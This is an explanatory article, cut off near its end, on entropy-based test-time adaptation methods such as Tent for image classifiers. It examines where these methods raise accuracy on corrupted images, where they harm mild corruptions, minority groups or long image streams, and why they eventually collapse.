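# Can entropy-based test-time adaptation be made safe? Accuracy gains on corrupted images and failures on hard groups

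## What is entropy-based test-time adaptation, and what would make it safe?

Test-time adaptation techniques update a trained machine-learning model during use, based on the unlabelled data it receives. In image classification, the model is a neural network that sorts photographs into a fixed set of classes, and the data are the photographs it is given to sort. Entropy-based methods adjust a few of the model's weights after each batch of images to make its predictions more confident. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known of these methods, Tent, in the paper of the same name.

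Test-time adaptation can improve accuracy on images that training did not prepare the model for, such as photographs taken in fog or through a dirty lens. But nobody corrects the model when it is wrong. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies test-time adaptation as a form of test-time learning, where a system changes its own state during use. It contrasts this with test-time scaling, where a system uses extra computation on a question and typically keeps no lasting change. In adaptation, an update based on a wrong prediction stays in the weights and affects predictions on later images.

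### Why accuracy falls on corrupted images

ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, correctly classifies about 76% of clean photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that its accuracy falls to 39.2% on images degraded by noise, blur, bad weather or compression. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports an average of 18.0% at the highest severity, with 58.9% on over-bright images but only 1.8% on images with impulse noise, a scatter of random specks.

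Corruption lowers accuracy partly because it changes the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Each number, or feature, measures how strongly some pattern is present. During training, the later layers adjust to each feature's usual range, and corruption moves the features out of that range. Schneider and colleagues tested this by recomputing the average and spread of every feature on the corrupted images, without changing the learned weights. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, which recovers roughly a third of the loss from corruption. The rest of the loss must have other causes, such as the information missing from a blurred photograph.

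Training on far more data narrows the gap. When Schneider and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, fresh statistics no longer helped, and they slightly increased the largest network's error. But *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that glass blur still cuts the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a large model trained on images paired with text, by 9.4%.

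### What the method may use

Test-time adaptation, in Wang and colleagues' strict sense, starts from any trained model that outputs probabilities and has computable gradients, and adapts it using only the test images. They rule out labels for the corrupted images, which would allow ordinary retraining, because a system in use has to answer before anyone can collect and annotate the new images. They also rule out the original training data, because a supplier may withhold it for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. Fine-tuning, by contrast, needs labelled examples of the new kind, and domain adaptation trains on the old labelled images and the new unlabelled ones together. Test-time training adds an extra task to the original training so that the model can keep training on that task at test time.

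In practice, some methods keep a very small amount of training data as a guide, as Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. In the usual setting, the model sees each batch once and updates once on it. All of the system's information about which answers are right then comes from the source model, meaning the trained model before any adaptation, so the source model is the natural baseline for judging harm.

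### Entropy

A classifier gives each class c a probability p_c, and the probabilities add up to one. The entropy of the prediction measures how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the classes heron, gull and crow, the three entropy terms, −p ln p, are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. They sum to an entropy of 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The more confident prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39. Entropy is zero when the model is completely certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is ln 3, or 1.10, for three classes and 6.91 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

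The entropy formula does not include the correct class. If the photograph shows a heron, moving from the first prediction to the second is an improvement. If it shows a crow, the same move halves the probability of the right answer, from 0.1 to 0.05, but entropy falls by the same amount. The loss used in supervised training distinguishes the two cases, but computing it requires a label. This loss, minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, falls from 0.36 to 0.11 for the heron and rises from 2.30 to 3.00 for the crow.

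Entropy minimization therefore assumes that confident predictions are mostly correct. Wang and colleagues had evidence for this from corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. Whether the assumption holds elsewhere depends on what the model's confidence is based on.

### Normalization layers

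Most methods confine their updates to the normalization layers, which keep features within a standard range. Such a layer works in two steps. It first subtracts a mean μ from the feature x and divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The mean and spread are measurements, while the scale and shift are weights set during training. The only weights Tent changes are the scale and shift, which make up less than 1% of the model.

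The source of μ and σ depends on the type of layer. During training, batch normalization computes them for each feature across a batch of images. In ordinary use, it relies on stored averages from the training set. These averages no longer fit when images are corrupted, so adaptation methods replace them with batch statistics, which are computed on the current test images. The model's answer for one image then depends on which others are in its batch. If a batch contains only dogs, for example, subtracting the mean can remove some of the information that identifies them as dogs. Schneider and colleagues needed batches of around 8 images before batch statistics alone beat the stored ones, and the gain levelled off after 16 to 32.

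Group normalization and layer normalization avoid this dependence on the rest of the batch because they compute the mean and spread within a single image. Group normalization does this over subsets of the image's features, and layer normalization over all of them. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) and *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) both found that models with these layers are more stable under adaptation and fail less often. Both attribute the good results of earlier work to test conditions that can easily fail to hold in real use: every image has the same kind of shift, images arrive in batches, and the classes appear evenly over time.

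### The benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by degrading ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with software. They used 15 types of corruption in four families:

- noise: Gaussian (as in low light), shot (from the graininess of light itself) and impulse (as from bit errors)
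- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 conditions and 3.75 million images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are built the same way from 10,000 small test images each, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the benchmark measures how well a model performs on corruptions it hasn't seen.

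Published averages often cover only the 15 corruption types at the highest severity. At that severity, Wang and colleagues measured error rates of 40.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 67.2% on CIFAR-100-C for source models without adaptation. Errors this high leave a lot of room for improvement, so a method can greatly improve these averages without showing that it preserves accuracy on mildly degraded images.

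The corruption benchmarks also have no group labels. ImageNet-C, for example, doesn't record whether a boat is on the water or on a trailer, so researchers can break results down only by class and condition. To test whether adaptation harms images that go against a correlation the model has learned, they need a dataset deliberately built to contain that correlation.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made such a dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, so the background is a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the label in training but may not later. Class and background together define four groups. In the two conflicting groups, waterbirds on land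 and landbirds on water, the shortcut points to the wrong class. The smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds and has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

ColoredMNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), goes further and reverses the shortcut at test. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label far more often in training than at test. The original version also flips a quarter of the labels at random, so in training colour predicts the label better than shape does, which encourages an ordinary model to rely on it. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% at test, where guessing would give 50%. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, which brought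 both datasets into comparisons of adaptation methods, describes a simpler version in which the digit determines the class.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Shortcut matches class in training | Shortcut matches class at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 95% | 50% |
| ColoredMNIST, original | Colour | 80% and 90%, in two training sets | 10% |
| ColoredMNIST, adaptation version | Colour | 80% | 10% |

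The usual measure for such data is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On Waterbirds, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) suggest that this happens because a large network can fit its training set perfectly by using the background for most images and memorising the few exceptions, which takes less memorising than a rule based on the birds would. Memorising those exceptions doesn't help the network classify new ones.

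Average accuracy can hide a large drop in a small group. The Waterbirds paper of 2019 weights each group by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land get a weight of 1.2%. A 20-point drop in that group's accuracy would lower the weighted average by less than a quarter of a point.

### Four tests of safety

Calling an adaptation method safe means that the model is no worse off for it than if it had stayed as it was. That can hold at several levels of detail, which give four tests. The accuracy of the adapted model should not fall below that of the source model:

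1. on average over all test images;
2. in any condition, that is, any one corruption at any one severity;
3. in any group;
4. at any stage of a long stream of images.

A model that never updates passes all four, so safety is only interesting together with some gain. The first test is the weakest. A method that harms no condition cannot harm the average over conditions, and the same goes for groups, but neither holds in reverse. An invented example with 1,000 bird photographs shows how the average can mislead:

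| Group | Images | Source model correct | Adapted model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 400 | 380 (95%) | 392 (98%) |
| Landbirds on water | 400 | 320 (80%) | 336 (84%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 100 | 90 (90%) | 94 (94%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 100 | 65 (65%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 855 (85.5%) | 872 (87.2%) |

With adaptation, the model classifies 32 more images correctly in the first three groups and 15 fewer in the last, waterbirds on land. Average accuracy rises by 1.7 points, which a paper could fairly report as progress, but accuracy on waterbirds on land falls from well over half to about half.

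In the Waterbirds experiments of *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a method named MEMO, which makes the model more confident about many altered copies of the same image, raised average accuracy from 92.14% to 92.47% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 70.87% to 64.69%. When worst-group accuracy falls, at least one group has lost accuracy. But worst-group accuracy can hold steady while a better-off group loses accuracy, so the third test calls for the accuracy of every group.

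An average can also hide the conditions where adaptation does harm. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods with the unadapted source model in each of the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Adaptation helped most on noise corruptions and least on weather corruptions, which accounted for most of the cases where it did worse than the source model. The pattern was nearly the same for all three methods, which suggests that the type of corruption matters more here than the choice of method.

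Standard experiments on ImageNet-C skip the fourth test because they restore the source model's weights before each new condition. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) instead ran methods through 7.5 million images whose corruptions change gradually, for example from fog to rain. On the easiest version of this stream, the source model averaged 34.1% accuracy and Tent averaged 3.9%. They say a method has collapsed when the adapted model is less accurate than the source model, and they found that an earlier stream, a tenth as long, was too short to reveal collapse in some methods. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also observed the decline without artificial corruptions, on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and on DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches and clip art.

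## How does the method work, and where does it help or harm?

Tent changes a model in two ways. It normalizes features with batch statistics instead of the stored ones, which involves no learning and does not affect later batches. It also adjusts the scale and shift parameters to lower the entropy of predictions on the test images, and these adjustments carry over from batch to batch. Published accuracy figures usually combine the effects of both changes, although the changes contribute very different amounts and either can do harm.

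### One update, step by step

Before the first test image arrives, Tent freezes every weight except the scale γ and shift β of the normalization layers, and it discards the stored means and variances. Each batch then goes through the same cycle:

1. The network processes the images. At each normalization layer it computes the mean and variance of every feature over this batch and normalizes with them.
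2. The last layer outputs class probabilities for each image. These are the system's answers.
3. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction and averages it over the batch, which gives the mean entropy H̄.
4. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working out how a small change in each weight would change a loss, gives the gradient of H̄ for every γ and β.
5. Tent moves every γ and β one small step against its gradient.
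6. The next batch starts from the new γ and β, with fresh batch statistics.

In its simplest form, with a step size η, the update is:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial \bar H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial \bar H}{\partial \beta}$$

Tent updates the model after making its predictions, so an update cannot help the batch that produced it. Wang and colleagues accepted this to save computation, since helping the current batch would take a second pass through the network. Their code, *tent.py*, runs each batch once, updates the model and returns the predictions made before the update. On the first batch, Tent therefore gives the same predictions as batch statistics alone, and any benefit from the entropy step must build up over later batches. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64, so the 50,000 images of one condition allow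 782 updates.

For a single image, entropy minimization has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that already leads. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues restrict Tent's updates to scales and shifts and make every image in the batch share them. When they let Tent update all the weights, it never did better than the source model. Updating only the last layer improved results at first but then made them worse.

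### What the entropy step does to a prediction

The two-class case shows the effect exactly. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by outputting one number, the logit a. A positive logit means cat and a negative one means dog. The sigmoid function turns the logit into the probability of cat, p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The entropy of the prediction is

$$H = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Its derivative with respect to p is ln((1−p)/p), which equals −a, because a = ln(p/(1−p)). The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1−p). By the chain rule,

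$$\frac{dH}{da} = \frac{dH}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{da} = -a\,p(1-p)$$

Minimizing entropy means moving against this gradient, so it pushes the logit by a·p(1−p) times the step size. Since p(1−p) is always positive, the push has the same sign as a. A prediction that leans towards cat or dog therefore moves further in that direction. The push is zero only at a = 0, where the model has no preference.

| Probability of cat, p | Logit, a | p(1−p) | Push on the logit | p after one step of size 1 |
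|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.097 | 0.623 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.198 | 0.916 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.045 | 0.9904 |

With two classes, entropy minimization pushes up the log-odds of the predicted class, a = log(p/(1−p)), with strength a·p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability of that class. The push at p = 0.9 is about twice the push at 0.6 and more than four times the push at 0.99. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) points out that it peaks near p = 0.82. The push is small for hesitant predictions because a is small, and for near-certain ones because p(1−p) is small.

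If the photograph at p = 0.9 actually shows a dog, the entropy step pushes the logit by +0.198, towards the wrong answer, whereas supervised training would push it by −0.9, towards the right one. At p = 0.99 the entropy push shrinks to +0.045, but still nothing corrects the mistake.

With more than two classes, each class i has its own logit. The derivatives in Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, imply that the push on it is

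$$p_i\,(\ln p_i + H)$$

For the earlier prediction of 0.7 heron, 0.2 gull and 0.1 crow, the pushes are +0.31, −0.16 and −0.15. The leading class always receives the largest push, so its probability rises. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) proves the same result for the case where every other class loses probability as the leader gains.

Mummadi and colleagues and Ma and colleagues see the weak push at high confidence as a flaw, because the most confident predictions are the most trustworthy. Late in adaptation, when most predictions have confidence above 0.82, the less confident ones dominate the update. Mummadi and colleagues proposed a loss whose push stays constant as confidence rises. Ma and colleagues first tried a simpler change. They split entropy into a part that rewards likely classes and a part that penalizes high confidence, then dropped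 the penalty so that confident predictions kept a strong push. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 41.7% for a ResNet-50 but fell from 53.1% to 48.6% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Ma and colleagues think the penalty helps reject predictions that are confident but wrong.

Tent can correct a prediction because it adjusts each image's logits only indirectly, through scales and shifts that all images share. Lowering entropy by adjusting a single image's logits directly would only strengthen the class that already leads. Tent instead averages the gradient for each shared weight over the batch, so an update that makes the model more confident on many clear images can move a doubtful image across the boundary to another class.

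Wang and colleagues have some evidence that what Tent learns from one set of images applies to others. They adapted a model on one set of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and tested it on a different set. When the two sets were the same size, the error was within 0.1 points of the error from adapting on the test images. Adapting on a larger set reduced the error from 37.3% to 34.2%. But changes that apply to other images can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

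### How much comes from batch statistics alone

In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) studied batch statistics without an entropy step, at about the same time as Schneider and colleagues. They recorded the features inside a small network and found that batch statistics returned most of them to their usual range. When they computed the statistics on the first batch of a condition and reused them for all later batches, performance dropped only slightly. Most of the gain therefore comes from measuring the corruption rather than from tailoring the statistics to each batch. The correction also has to start early in the network. Applying it only at the last normalization layer made the model worse than using the stored statistics throughout.

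Comparing three versions of the same model separates this gain from the gain due to the entropy step. The first row in the table below comes from *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, the next two from Wang and colleagues, and the last from *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*.

| Benchmark | Source model | Batch statistics alone | Tent | Entropy step's share of the gain |
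|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 18.0% | 31.5% | 42.7% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 | 32.8% | 57.4% | 62.7% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 59.2% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10-C, all severities | 73.5% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 8% |

On CIFAR-10-C, roughly nine-tenths of the accuracy gain credited to Tent comes from recomputing means and variances. On ImageNet-C, the entropy step supplies nearly half of the gain. One reason may be that ImageNet-C has five times as many images per condition, which allows more updates. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the entropy step also supplies a larger share on CIFAR-100-C than on CIFAR-10-C, though the two datasets have the same number of images.

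In models without batch normalization, Tent's effect comes entirely from the entropy step, because there are no stored statistics to replace. ViT-B/16, which uses layer normalization, is one such model. Ma and colleagues measured its accuracy on ImageNet-C at 38.8% without adaptation and 53.1% with Tent, a gain of 14.3 points.

The two changes also affect the features differently. Wang and colleagues found that batch statistics moved the features of noisy images back towards those of the clean originals, while Tent moved them further away and closer to those of a model trained with the correct labels for the noisy images. That suggests the entropy step does more than undo the corruption. Its effect is uneven, though. Across the 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C, larger drops in entropy tended to come with larger drops in supervised loss, but the rank correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would mean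 both drops ranked the conditions in the same order.

In its original 2020 evaluation on ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0% averaged over all severities, compared with 49.9% for batch statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained on adversarially chosen noise. Adding stylized images to that training reduced the error to 47.4%. Without retraining, Tent improved on the noise-trained network for every corruption type except noise. A slower version that adapts on all the images before predicting reached 42.3%. Later methods have lower error. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, which uses only severity 5, reports an error of 57.3% for Tent and 52.0% for EATA, which updates only on images it classifies as reliable.

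The entropy step also slows the model down, since backpropagation takes longer than prediction. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* simulated a camera that keeps sending images while the model adapts. Tent could then adapt on only about one batch in three, and its error rose from 57.3% to 61.6%. Using batch statistics alone takes almost no extra time, so the error for that method stayed at 68.5%, and Tent's lead shrank from 11.2 points to 6.9.

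### Results in 75 conditions

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (August 2026) gives the most detailed published breakdown of where these methods help, based on an experiment on CIFAR-10-C. The source model is WRN-28-10, a wide residual network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The experiment tested the source model, batch statistics alone, Tent and a version of EATA on 10,000 images in each of the 75 conditions, in batches of 200. Every method received the same batches and started each condition with a new copy of the source model.

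Averaged over all conditions, batch statistics raised accuracy over the source model by 12.17 points (95% confidence interval 9.40 to 15.10), and Tent raised it by 13.29 points (10.28 to 16.29). Because these intervals overlap, the paper doesn't conclude which method is better. That seems overcautious. The intervals are wide mainly because some conditions are much harder than others, which affects both methods alike, and Tent was more accurate at every severity and in every family of corruptions.

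| Severity | Source model | Batch statistics alone | Tent | Tent's gain over the source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 3.97 |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% | 7.78 |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 12.63 |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% | 17.15 |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 24.93 |

The severity-5 figure agrees with an earlier run. *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes* (2022) reports 18.58% error, or 81.42% accuracy, for Tent on the same architecture.

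Tent raised accuracy by 27.95 points on noise corruptions, 15.42 on blur, 8.37 on digital corruptions and 5.10 on weather. The gains were mostly larger where the source model had lost more accuracy. The source model stays fairly accurate under most weather and digital corruptions, so Tent has less to recover there.

Impulse noise at severity 5 was the hardest condition. The source model classified 27.08% of the images correctly, batch statistics raised this to 63.73%, and Tent reached 66.96%. Tent had its largest lead over the other adaptation methods here, but the entropy step accounted for only 3.2 of the 39.9 points gained.

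Batch size affected the two methods differently. On six of the corruptions, at severities 3 and 5, average accuracy with batch statistics rose from 82.27% to 83.35% to 83.62% as the batch grew from 32 to 128 to 512 images. With Tent, it rose from 83.82% to 85.06%, then fell to 84.77%. Larger batches give better estimates of the mean and variance, which may explain the gains, but they also give Tent fewer updates, which may explain the drop. Over 10,000 images, Tent takes 313 steps at a batch size of 32 and 20 at 512. The experiment did not vary estimate quality and the number of updates separately, so this explanation is a guess.

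### Why mild corruptions suffer

Tent did worse than the source model in 6 of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Batch statistics alone did worse in the same 6 and on fog at severity 2. So both methods fail the second test of safety, which allows no condition to get worse, though they pass the first by a wide margin.

The losses are small. On the mildest brightness change, batch statistics lowered accuracy by 0.79 points and Tent by 1.14, a net loss of 79 and 114 images out of 10,000. But the losses occur where an operator would least expect them, on images that the source model already handles well. Its accuracy was at least 90% in the affected conditions, and *Tent Example*, a demonstration with the same network, reports 94.78% on clean images. Adaptation could therefore gain a few points at best.

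Accuracy can fall on mildly corrupted images, not just fail to improve, and the loss starts with the batch statistics. The stored mean of a feature comes from the whole training set, while the batch mean comes from only 200 images. If the feature varies between images with a standard deviation of σ, the average over n images is typically off by σ/√n, or 0.07σ for n = 200. This treats each image as a single measurement, and features measured at many places in an image give a somewhat better estimate. The batch mean is far better than the stored mean when heavy noise has moved the true mean by a large fraction of σ, but it is usually worse when a slight brightening has moved the true mean by 0.02σ. Training photographs already vary in brightness, haze and contrast, so mild versions of these corruptions probably change the averages very little.

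Two experiments on uncorrupted photographs fit this account. Nado and colleagues tested ImageNet-v2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet. The stored statistics still fit these images, and replacing them lowered accuracy from 62.02% to 58.32%. Schneider and colleagues found that on ordinary ImageNet photographs the loss in accuracy disappears as the batch grows, as it should if the cause is error in the estimates.

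The entropy step then lowers accuracy further. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* emphasizes this step, arguing that when predictions are already accurate and confident, sharpening them can help little and may overshoot. It describes recomputing the statistics as close to doing nothing in these conditions, and therefore safer, but its results don't fit that description well. On the mildest brightness change, batch statistics account for 0.79 of the 1.14 points that Tent lost, and they did harm in one more condition than Tent did. The experiment also didn't record the confidence of individual predictions, which would show whether sharpening overshot.

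One remedy is to blend the two sets of statistics. Schneider and colleagues average them as if the stored mean μ_s came from N images and the batch mean μ_t from n:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

They do the same for the variance, and for batches of fewer than 32 images they recommend an N between 8 and 128. *SITA* (Khurana, Paul and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, because the stored statistics are precise but may be wrong for the new images, while the batch statistics are right on average but noisy. The milder the corruption, the more weight the stored statistics should get. But a fixed N has to suit all conditions, and the strength of the corruption isn't known in advance.

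With other models, the harm extends beyond mild corruptions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, trained three copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Batch statistics raised average accuracy from 57.48% to 78.02%, but lowered accuracy on brightness from 91.2% to 90.6%, on elastic stretching from 76.8% to 76.6%, and on JPEG compression from 73.1% to 71.4%. The source model misclassified more than a quarter of the JPEG-compressed images, so it had plenty of room to improve. In *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, batch statistics also raised the error on severe defocus blur in ImageNet-C from 82.1% to 85.0%. Blending in the stored statistics reduced the error to 80.1%, and Tent reduced it to 72.0%.

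The list of six or seven harmful conditions is therefore specific to one network on one dataset. But for all three networks, adaptation can do harm in some conditions even when the average gain is large.

### Longer streams and harder shifts

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* also ran the methods through 256 batches without a reset, cycling through six corruptions at severity 5. None of them collapsed. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.37% to 76.37% when Gaussian noise returned. Batch statistics, which keep nothing from earlier batches, scored 72.46% both times, so the images were probably the same, and Tent may have improved because it had already adapted on them. At 200 images per batch, the stream would total 51,200 images, less than 1% of the 7.5 million on which Press and colleagues saw Tent collapse, so the result is weak evidence about long use.

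Tent can also fail quickly when the new images are very different from the training images. When Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a model trained on MNIST's handwritten digits to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the model's error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. When they adapted a model from SVHN to MNIST, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

A poor source model alone does not explain the failure. Under severe impulse noise, the CIFAR-10 model had an error of 72.9%, slightly higher than the digit model's, yet Tent more than doubled its accuracy. Using the batch statistics had already raised accuracy to 63.73%, so the entropy step mostly reinforced correct predictions. The step mostly reinforces errors if most predictions are still wrong after the statistics change.

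## Why does sharpening predictions first help and then fail?

The usual explanation for Tent's gains is that confident predictions tend to be right. If so, lowering entropy should help while correct predictions dominate the updates and hurt once wrong predictions dominate. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing the correct predictions.

They used ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 and set some aside to measure accuracy. From the rest, they dropped every image the model classified correctly before adaptation, then ran Tent for 1,000 updates on what was left, so every prediction Tent sharpened was wrong at the start. Accuracy on the held-out images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 points when Tent used all the images. Even when they dropped every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy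 rose by 7.88 points.

The model was also more confident on the dropped images. These images, which it had classified correctly, made up 45% of the set and had a mean entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the whole set. The other 55% must have averaged about 3.65, the entropy of an even split between 38 classes. Press and colleagues got similar results when they dropped low-entropy images instead of correctly classified ones.

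Wrong predictions can help because Tent updates weights that all images share. The effect of an update depends on how the entropy gradient relates to the gradient of the supervised loss L, which Tent cannot compute. If θ stands for the scales and shifts, a small step of size η changes the loss as follows:

$$L(\theta - \eta\nabla \bar H) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla \bar H$$

The loss falls when the dot product of the two gradients is positive, meaning that they point in broadly the same direction. Niu and colleagues cite this condition from the original work on test-time training. A noisy image of a heron that the model mistakes for a gull could still contribute to an update that lowers the loss, if sharpening "gull" also strengthens features that separate birds from noise. But the gradients change as the weights change, and Niu and colleagues report that existing theory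 does not guarantee that test-time adaptation will work in every case.

The experiment shows that Tent doesn't need correct predictions to get started, but they may still matter later. As the model improved, it probably began to classify some of the remaining images correctly, and later updates could build on those. Press and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from batch statistics alone, which need no correct predictions. They ran this test on only one corruption, at medium severity.

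### Clustering, then drift

Press and colleagues attribute their result to clustering. An image's embedding, the list of features that reaches the network's last layer, can be pictured as a point in space. Similar images have nearby embeddings and receive similar gradients, so entropy minimization gathers them into tighter groups, whether or not the model labels the group correctly. Accuracy improves if a group gathers near the clean images of its class, because the last layer learned to recognize the class there.

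To follow this process, they ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates. At Tent's usual batch size of 64, that would be 3.2 million images, or 64 passes through one ImageNet-C condition. Many ImageNet classes are hard to tell apart, so they analysed only 16 classes, which contain about a fifth of the images. They grouped the embeddings into 16 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, and computed two measures.

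The Silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For one embedding, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the Silhouette score is the average of s over all embeddings. It ranges from −1 to 1. An embedding with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. The calculation uses no labels, so a tight cluster of misclassified images also scores well.

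The Shift distance measures how far the clusters lie from clean images. Let m₁ to m₁₆ be the cluster centres and c₁ to c₁₆ the average embeddings of the 16 classes on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A matching algorithm pairs every centre with a different class, choosing the pairing π with the smallest average distance:

$$D = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \lVert m_k - c_{\pi(k)}\rVert$$

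Press and colleagues computed both measures on ImageNet-C and two other collections of corrupted ImageNet images. They split each run at its point of highest accuracy, which came earlier for some datasets than for others. The Silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both before and after the peak. Before the peak, larger rises in the score went with larger accuracy gains (correlation 0.70), while the Shift distance changed little and sometimes fell. After the peak, the Shift distance grew markedly, and larger increases went with larger accuracy losses (correlation −0.79).

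On this account, entropy minimization tightens clusters throughout adaptation. This raises accuracy while the clusters stay close to the clean classes, but accuracy falls once they drift away.

Press and colleagues compare Tent's adaptation to expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and refitting the clusters to those points. Tent's predictions correspond to the assignments and its weight updates to the refitting. Ordinary clustering leaves the data points fixed, but Tent moves them. In a small simulation with movable points, each class gathered around the right centre if the centres started in good positions. If the centres started slightly off, the points first formed good clusters and later mixed the classes, so a poor starting position can also lead to late failure.

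The correlation of −0.79 does not establish that drift causes the loss of accuracy, because drift could be a symptom of collapse. If the model starts to put nearly every image in one class and all the embeddings gather in one place, the matching algorithm must still pair the 16 centres with 16 different classes. Most of those classes now lie far away, so the Shift distance rises.

The two phases also do not always occur. In the earlier RDumb experiments, Tent kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 million images. Press and colleagues, who use changed predictions to estimate accuracy without labels, found that adaptation changed only zero to five predictions per dataset on CIFAR-10-C. They treat CIFAR-10 as an outlier, so long runs on it are poor evidence that a method is safe on larger problems.

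### Prediction bias and its feedback loop

Some models collapse within a single pass through the data, which drift over tens of thousands of updates does not explain. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trace the cause to the source model's predictions before adaptation begins. They focus on prediction bias, a mismatch between how often the model predicts each class and how often that class occurs.

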